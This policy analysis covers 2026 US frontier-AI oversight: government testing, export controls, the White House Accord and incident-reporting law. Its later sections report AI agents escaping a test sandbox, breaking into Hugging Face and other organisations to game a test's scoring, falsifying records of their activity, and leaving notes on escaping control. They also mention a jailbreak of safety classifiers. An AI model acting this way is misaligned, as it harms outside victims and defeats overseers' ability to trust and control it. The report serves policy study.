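By early May the White House was negotiating a testing arrangement with the leading developers. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the companies were cooperating partly to avoid something more severe.

### The Commerce Department's testers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was the obvious office to examine Mythos. In April it got a new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, but the White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and in February the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk".

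Few people know how to test frontier models, and most of them have worked for the companies that make them. A government tester who came from a developer has a possible conflict of interest, but a rule barring Burns from decisions about Anthropic would have harmed CAISI less than losing its director.

In May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those its predecessor had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called the new policy a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off approach. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section about the three agreements from its website without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

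CAISI has about $15 million to spend this year. Congress appropriated $10 million of that. The rest is half of a $10 million loan that CAISI got from a federal technology fund and is spreading over two years. The export-control bureau in the same department has $122 million for enforcement alone.

CAISI has gained real experience from forty evaluations, and Transformer reports that it has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. But outsiders can't tell how thorough the tests were. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their summer models list several weaknesses found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but it can't show this while it is barred from publishing.

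### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Officials argued for weeks over how strict Trump's order on frontier models should be. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that an early draft would have made testing mandatory. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) adds that the administration cut the review period from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed the order on 2 June.

The order, published in the Federal Register, sets out a process that depends on the developer's agreement from beginning to end.

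1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide what level should count as dangerous. They had 60 days to do this, until 1 August.
2. A developer may ask the government to assess a model that it is still building. The NSA's director decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model", after consulting the White House's cyber director, its science adviser and the head of CISA.
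3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They might include power companies or banks that need to find their own weaknesses first.

If a developer wants a group of banks to start using a covered model on 1 October, officials could begin testing it on 1 September. The public launch might come weeks after the banks get access, so the government could learn about the model well before most people can use it.

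Section 3(c), the no-licence clause, stops officials from citing the testing programme as a source of licensing power, but they can still turn to other laws because section 5(a) preserves all existing agency powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department demanded a licence under a 2018 statute.

DOE has no task in the order, although Trump gave it some in a separate memorandum three days later. Leaving out the weapons laboratories makes some sense, because the benchmark covers only hacking. The order does not mention CAISI, although the framework's drafters had to consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A Commerce spokesperson declined to explain the omission to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

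The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several other gaps. Trump provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the new clearinghouse for software flaws. A major developer could decline to take part, or 30 days could be too short to find a problem. Storing details of the strongest models on federal computers would also give hackers a reason to attack those computers.

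### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale, with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable and found a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes.

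A letter from Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

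#### Who decided

Lutnick signed the letter, but he may not have been the main decision-maker. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders, in which Lutnick mattered somewhat less. The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The administration had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China.

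Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, gave Congress a different account in July, saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that CAISI handled assessments. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence. The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, since officials could have read CAISI's results and then decided on other grounds. Nobody outside the government can check, because CAISI's assessment is not public.

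Kessler also confirmed that the letter did not go through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but Commerce can impose a new licence requirement on a single company by letter without their approval, so DOE had no formal say.

#### Under what law

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

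Neither power fits a chatbot well. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had also advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Fable's users receive answers, while the model's parameters stay on a server. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to civilians in Norway and army officers in China.

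Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. The government's best argument was a factual one, that a model as good at hacking as Mythos would plainly interest foreign intelligence services. That argument supports controls aimed at those services better than it supports requiring a licence for every foreigner.

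*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie 2026) points out that using export law this way has an odd result. The government can most easily restrict a model that its developer keeps on its own servers, even though the developer can watch for misuse there and cut off a bad customer. Models whose weights anyone can download had so far escaped such restrictions, because nobody can contain them after publication.

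#### On what evidence

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit.

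If that is right, taking Fable offline removed only what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but it named the models it had compared, so Amazon or the government could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but the public has only the company's account of that verdict.

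The administration's account focuses more on Anthropic's conduct. Sacks said that chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak and that officials imposed the controls reluctantly. Fortune (2026) reported that others in the administration called the controls a last resort after hours of asking the company to work with them. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also cites a fear that China would copy the model by distillation. This concern was more serious than the jailbreak, but it applied to every frontier model on public sale.

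On the published evidence, the jailbreak was a weak reason to withdraw a product on a 90-minute deadline. Officials did get concessions from Anthropic, which trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

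Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. A regulator could use a scale like this but would have to score jailbreaks itself.

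### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month when the White House asked it to limit the launch. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request, which was to start with a small set of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the offices intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

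OpenAI agreed, and released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected to stagger the launch but not to need government approval for each customer. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it "keeps the best tools from users".

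CAISI then did more testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

The two White House offices cited no statute in their request, but OpenAI, which had just seen its rival lose two products, complied. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", a phrase that a White House official disputed. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about releases rested entirely with the companies. This is legally correct but hard to reconcile with Lutnick's wish to see the model approved.

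The public evidence for holding back GPT-5.6 is even thinner than the evidence against Fable, since it consists mainly of an anonymous comparison with Mythos. But the intervention was much milder. A company loses less from launching 13 days late than from withdrawing a product that customers have already built into their work. CAISI also had time to test the model before its wide release, as a testing programme is supposed to ensure.

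### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August, but the White House did not make it public. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by then AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems several times, and lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Several senators wrote to the administration asking what the framework contained.

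It makes sense to keep the benchmark secret, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to score below the threshold, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. The government could still publish a rule that names the official who decides, sets a deadline for the decision and explains how a company can contest it, since none of this would reveal the test questions.

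The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* objects mainly to the opportunities for favouritism. The think tank, a critic of Trump, argues that under secret rules officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. They could also delay one company's model and clear one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The think tank presents these examples as hypothetical. It accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

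Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic, and that some people connected the letter to the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied any connection. OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House but also had to delay GPT-5.6, which counts against the theory that officials cared only about punishing Anthropic.

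Officials talked with OpenAI, and GPT-5.6 was briefly delayed, but they gave Anthropic an ultimatum. Favouritism could explain the difference, but so could timing, because Fable had already been released and GPT-5.6 had not. OpenAI had also involved officials early, though Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks before launch to test Fable's safeguards. Without published criteria, it is impossible to tell these explanations apart, and officials who acted honestly cannot show that they did.

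Supporters of the flexible approach also have a reasonable case. Mythos appeared in April, and the government had a policy by June and had restricted or tested two companies' models by July, while Congress passed nothing. A statute might also fix a threshold that soon becomes obsolete, whereas the NSA can update its benchmark whenever models improve. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The GPT-5.6 tests took about two weeks, while the Romney bill of 2024 would have allowed 90 days for a first review.

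This defence is weaker because the cooperation was not entirely voluntary. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that cooperates under that threat may act as a regulated company would, but it has no statute to point to when officials ask for too much. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the same hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

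Some of this would be easy to fix without Congress. Mayer Brown suggested that the bureau could publish technical criteria under an existing category for newly controlled technologies, so that every developer knew what would trigger a restriction. Even while protesting against the June letter, Anthropic went further and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

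Another idea was a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA charges its members fees, writes rules for them, inspects their books and can fine them or expel them from the business. An AI version could pay industry salaries and change its rules faster than a government department could. But FINRA's power comes from the law, which generally requires firms that deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. If companies could leave an AI watchdog, it would resemble a trade association.

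### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration chose a looser arrangement than an AI equivalent of FINRA. The White House Accord of 29 September came after technology executives suggested that developers should slow down or risk losing control of their systems. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four commitments at length.

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
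- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

This arrangement is familiar from corporate finance, where internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and a board committee all check the same books. But public companies have to follow common accounting standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the AI agreement doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company therefore chooses its own controls, and its auditor checks whether they work.

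A company might set an alarm to go off whenever an AI agent copies more than ten gigabytes of data. It would pass its audit if the auditor confirmed that the alarm worked, even if nobody had asked whether an agent could do serious harm by copying one gigabyte.

Trump praised the signatories for "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the companies accepted in the document that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This will make it harder for them to argue that such rules are unworkable. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six signatories.

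On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton as the force's head and lists three other leaders: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. None of the four comes from DOE or Commerce, the two departments whose staff have done most of the known testing.

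About a week later, the Force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately, according to Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). This instruction was closer to binding than anything in the Accord, but the Accord sets no penalty for a company that doesn't report an incident.

Kupor defended the approach in a 12 October interview reported by MeriTalk. He said that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify their work and take enforcement action, so the government would not just wait for companies to vouch for themselves. He also argued that product-liability law already gives developers a reason to be careful, and that slowing down at home would not stop other countries. Verification would correct the main fault of self-policing, but Kupor did not explain which officials would do it or what would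 give them access to a company that refused.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to recommend how the government should handle AI, so it should finish in mid-February 2027. Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control and accountability of models.

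The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the Force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates they agreed on.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
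| End of December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene a board committee that checks compliance |

The order of these dates is awkward, because companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. The audits have no completion deadline, so the board committee might meet before the auditor has found anything. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. Still, the dates are an improvement on the September text, because a journalist or a member of Congress can now ask on 1 January whether each company has an auditor.

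### Assessors inside the companies

Two of the signatories had already given outside evaluators access. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six employees of METR access similar to that of its own staff. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. In mid-November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with four organisations, including METR.

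| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

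An assessor with this kind of access can learn things that testing the finished model would not reveal. For example, someone with an employee's access might quickly come across an internal message in which staff warned that a safeguard kept failing, while CAISI could test the model for a month without learning of the warning.

The right to publish matters almost as much, and private assessors have more freedom to do so than the government's testers, whom the administration has barred from publishing since June. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Redactions could weaken the assessors' right to publish. A company has to protect its trade secrets and the details of unrepaired flaws, but the most embarrassing part of a report may also be the most confidential. Readers could better judge the redactions if each report stated how much the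 company had removed and why.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Their daily work is similar, but their legal position is different. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because the company invited it. If METR found a serious danger that Anthropic declined to fix, it could publish a report but could not stop a release.

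The Accord lets companies use an "auditor or evaluator", so organisations like these might meet its third commitment. Relying on them for the whole industry would mean building up a profession that barely exists. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) discussed this in its comments on a frontier developer's blueprint for regulation, which assumed that private assessors would do the work. The institute suggested that a government team could be faster and more independent, since it would have only about five frontier developers to examine. The blueprint covered liability in a single principle, but the institute thought the blueprint's other duties would have consequences only if developers were liable for severe harm.

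## After an accident: who can investigate and who can punish

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The known damage was small, but officials had to decide for the first time what to do about a company whose AI had carried out a cyberattack that no person had ordered. Most of the available laws deal with either the victim of a hack or a person who intended one.

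### The July intrusions

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated group of computers with no direct connection to the internet. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a stronger, unreleased model got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test.

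The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. On 16 July it announced the break-in, without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It wrote that its security team had noticed unusual activity, but Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI's announcement gives no date for its team's discovery.

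Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported six runs in which Claude had got into the systems of three real organisations. Claude did not have to escape the test environment, because a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran it, had left an internet connection open, although Claude had been told there was none. The earliest intrusion was in April. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and might never have learned of them without the company's search.

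Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over 'rogue' AI agents* reports that Meta later disclosed a similar intrusion, which it also traced to a mistake by Irregular. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than $500,000 a day (Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026)). At that rate, 30 days costs $15 million, roughly what CAISI has to spend this year. A state attorney general who obtained all the records could not afford to repeat the search.

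The most detailed outside account came from three researchers OpenAI had invited, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at the company and published their assessment on 26 August. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises their findings. More than 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The researchers also revised OpenAI's explanation. The attack seems to have been mainly a way to learn how the test's scoring system worked, and only secondarily a search for answers.

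But the researchers did not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing, which is what a prosecutor would most want to know. They also could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, according to Senator Hawley.

In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama opened an investigation on 24 August, and California opened one in September. Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to produce documents, though Mission Local reported that earlier demands from members of Congress had achieved little. By early December, California had sued OpenAI, but no court or agency had announced a penalty against any of the companies.

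### What developers must report to the states

Only California had a law in force in July that required AI incidents to be reported. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report four kinds of critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
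- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
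- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

New York's RAISE Act has a much shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, aligning some of its key definitions with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The California penalty below comes from the law firm Fisher Phillips. The New York penalties come from eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, which described the version Hochul first signed.

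| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general |

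California has a faster rule for emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's new office can write detailed rules, so it could clarify a vague term without waiting for legislators. Victims cannot sue under the New York act, as the insurance publisher IRMI points out, so enforcement depends on the attorney general.

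Illinois's law, SB 315, defines a critical safety incident the same way as the other two, but unlike them it requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. An auditor could find an intrusion that the developer had missed, as Anthropic's own search did in July, or had kept to itself. A reporting duty cannot reveal an intrusion the developer has missed, because a company can report only incidents it has discovered.

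### California's first year

OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the attack with the definition soon after the disclosure. Nobody was hurt and the losses were far below $1 billion, so only the rule about deception could apply. At the time, outsiders did not know whether the agents had hidden anything from OpenAI.

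METR's assessment later supplied some evidence of deception. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified part of the record of what they were doing, though on a small scale. California's law excludes tests meant to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads too much into the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. The requirement that the incident show a materially higher risk of catastrophe is harder to meet. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the attack did not meet that threshold.

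Anthropic's three incidents fit the definition even less well because, by the company's account, Claude never deliberately tried to escape its test environment. In one incident the model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, but Anthropic could see that recognition in the model's written reasoning, so this is hard to call deception. SB 53 was meant to give officials early warning, but in practice a company must report only after people are hurt, or after it has concluded that its own model is getting closer to causing a catastrophe. Even a mandatory report could have been very short, since the form only has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally.

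The public cannot tell how many reports the state has received. The reports are exempt from records requests, and companies' trade secrets may be blacked out even in the copies legislators see (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. Enforcement has been just as hard to follow. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

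Few people now defend the reporting threshold. OpenAI, which opposed California's legislation in 2024, has asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing for attacks on outside companies (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call California's law a "critical first step" but want the state to ensure it learns enough about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody is harmed, and that officials have the power to investigate afterwards. Their reporting rule is better for early warning, and complying would take a company little work if the first report could be brief.

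#### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its safety, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up profits from practices the state considers risky. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

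The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The state alleges at least 80 incidents.

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

OpenAI spends more than that on its record search in half a day. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, and by that count a million misled users would raise the maximum penalty to $2.5 billion. OpenAI could therefore owe far more over the claim that it misled the public than over the number of intrusions.

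The case also shows how slowly a prosecutor gets evidence from an unwilling company. Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). No court has tested that allegation. If it is accurate, the three invited researchers from METR and Redwood learned more in six days than Bonta did in about six weeks.

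### What federal officials can do

President Trump has argued that new regulation is unnecessary because the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies can "rein things in". These bodies have strong powers to obtain evidence, but much weaker powers to punish a developer for an attack that nobody ordered.

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors have to show that a defendant accessed a computer without permission and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not consider such a charge under the present law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an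 indictment. The comparison explains why people find the result unfair, but a prosecution would still lack an employee who meant to do it.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, thinks this defence will eventually fail because, after several incidents, no developer can claim not to know what its agents might do. But knowing that an agent might escape is different from intending it to enter a particular computer. That knowledge is better evidence of carelessness than of a crime, so the argument would probably be more useful to a victim seeking damages than to a prosecutor.

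The FBI can investigate without knowing whether charges will follow. A federal grand jury can demand documents and testimony, and a judge can issue a search warrant if there is probable cause to believe that a particular place contains evidence of a crime. A company that destroyed its logs to obstruct investigators would be committing a crime regardless of what its model had done. But if prosecutors decide not to bring charges, they normally publish nothing, so other developers cannot learn from the case.

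The FTC can act without proving intent, because it polices "unfair or deceptive" business practices. At the end of September it confirmed an investigation of the whole industry and plans to demand documents and question executives. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who avoids "anthropomorphizing" these tools and thinks companies should be liable for the harm their products cause. If a developer promised strict controls and did not have them, that would be an ordinary deception case.

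The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law. It has to obtain an order first and can then seek fines if the company breaks it. Ferguson also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, so he is helping to write the administration's AI policy while investigating the companies it affects. The FTC wants information from METR too. If evaluators have to tell investigators what they learn inside a company, some companies may stop inviting them.

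Other federal rules mostly require the victim to report.

- Securities disclosure. A company listed on a stock exchange has four business days to tell investors about a cyber incident, counting from when it decides that the incident is material. The rule covers incidents that harm the company's own systems or data. OpenAI was still preparing to sell shares to the public in August, so it did not apply.
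- Critical infrastructure. An act of 2022 will give operators such as power companies and hospitals 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, but only once CISA's detailed rule takes effect. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline that Congress had set for the rule.

A developer whose model attacks someone else is outside both, unless the model also damages the developer's own systems.

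Victims could also sue. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), these suits would most likely be for negligence, so the victim would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against harm it could foresee. Each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), a California statute also seems to stop defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy. The hacking law allows civil suits too (Alston & Bird, 2026), but they face the same difficulty over intent.

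A lawsuit requires a victim willing to sue. Hugging Face thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and received access to its models for cyber defence. Cooperating may have been sensible for Hugging Face, but it means a court may never examine the evidence on its behalf.

### What an accident board can do that a prosecutor cannot

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and major accidents on railways, roads and water. It was originally tied to the Department of Transportation. In 1974, the same year it split the Atomic Energy Commission, Congress made the NTSB fully independent because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator was at fault.

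The board can open an investigation without suspecting a crime. Its staff take charge of the wreckage and the flight recorder, and can subpoena documents and witnesses. The airline and the manufacturer lend engineers to the investigation, but the board writes its conclusions without them. It then publishes the probable cause and recommends changes to anyone who could prevent a similar accident. The transportation secretary has 90 days to answer recommendations addressed to the department. Lawyers cannot use the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. If the attorney general decides that someone probably caused the crash deliberately, the FBI takes the lead.

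An investigation like this would have suited the July incidents. Anthropic and Meta both traced their intrusions to test environments run by Irregular. A prosecutor would find little to pursue, since everyone involved seems to have made an honest mistake. An accident board would ask which other developers used the same contractor, warn them within days, and recommend a standard check before each test that the sandbox is closed.

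It could also have investigated further than METR and Redwood did. Its staff could have stayed for months and used a subpoena to find out when OpenAI's employees first knew about the message boards, which agents had been using since May.

The nearest equivalent for computers was the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of federal officials and industry experts that the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 under an executive order from President Biden. Its best-known report, from 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had read American officials' email on Microsoft's servers. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft promised extensive changes, even though the board had no power to punish it.

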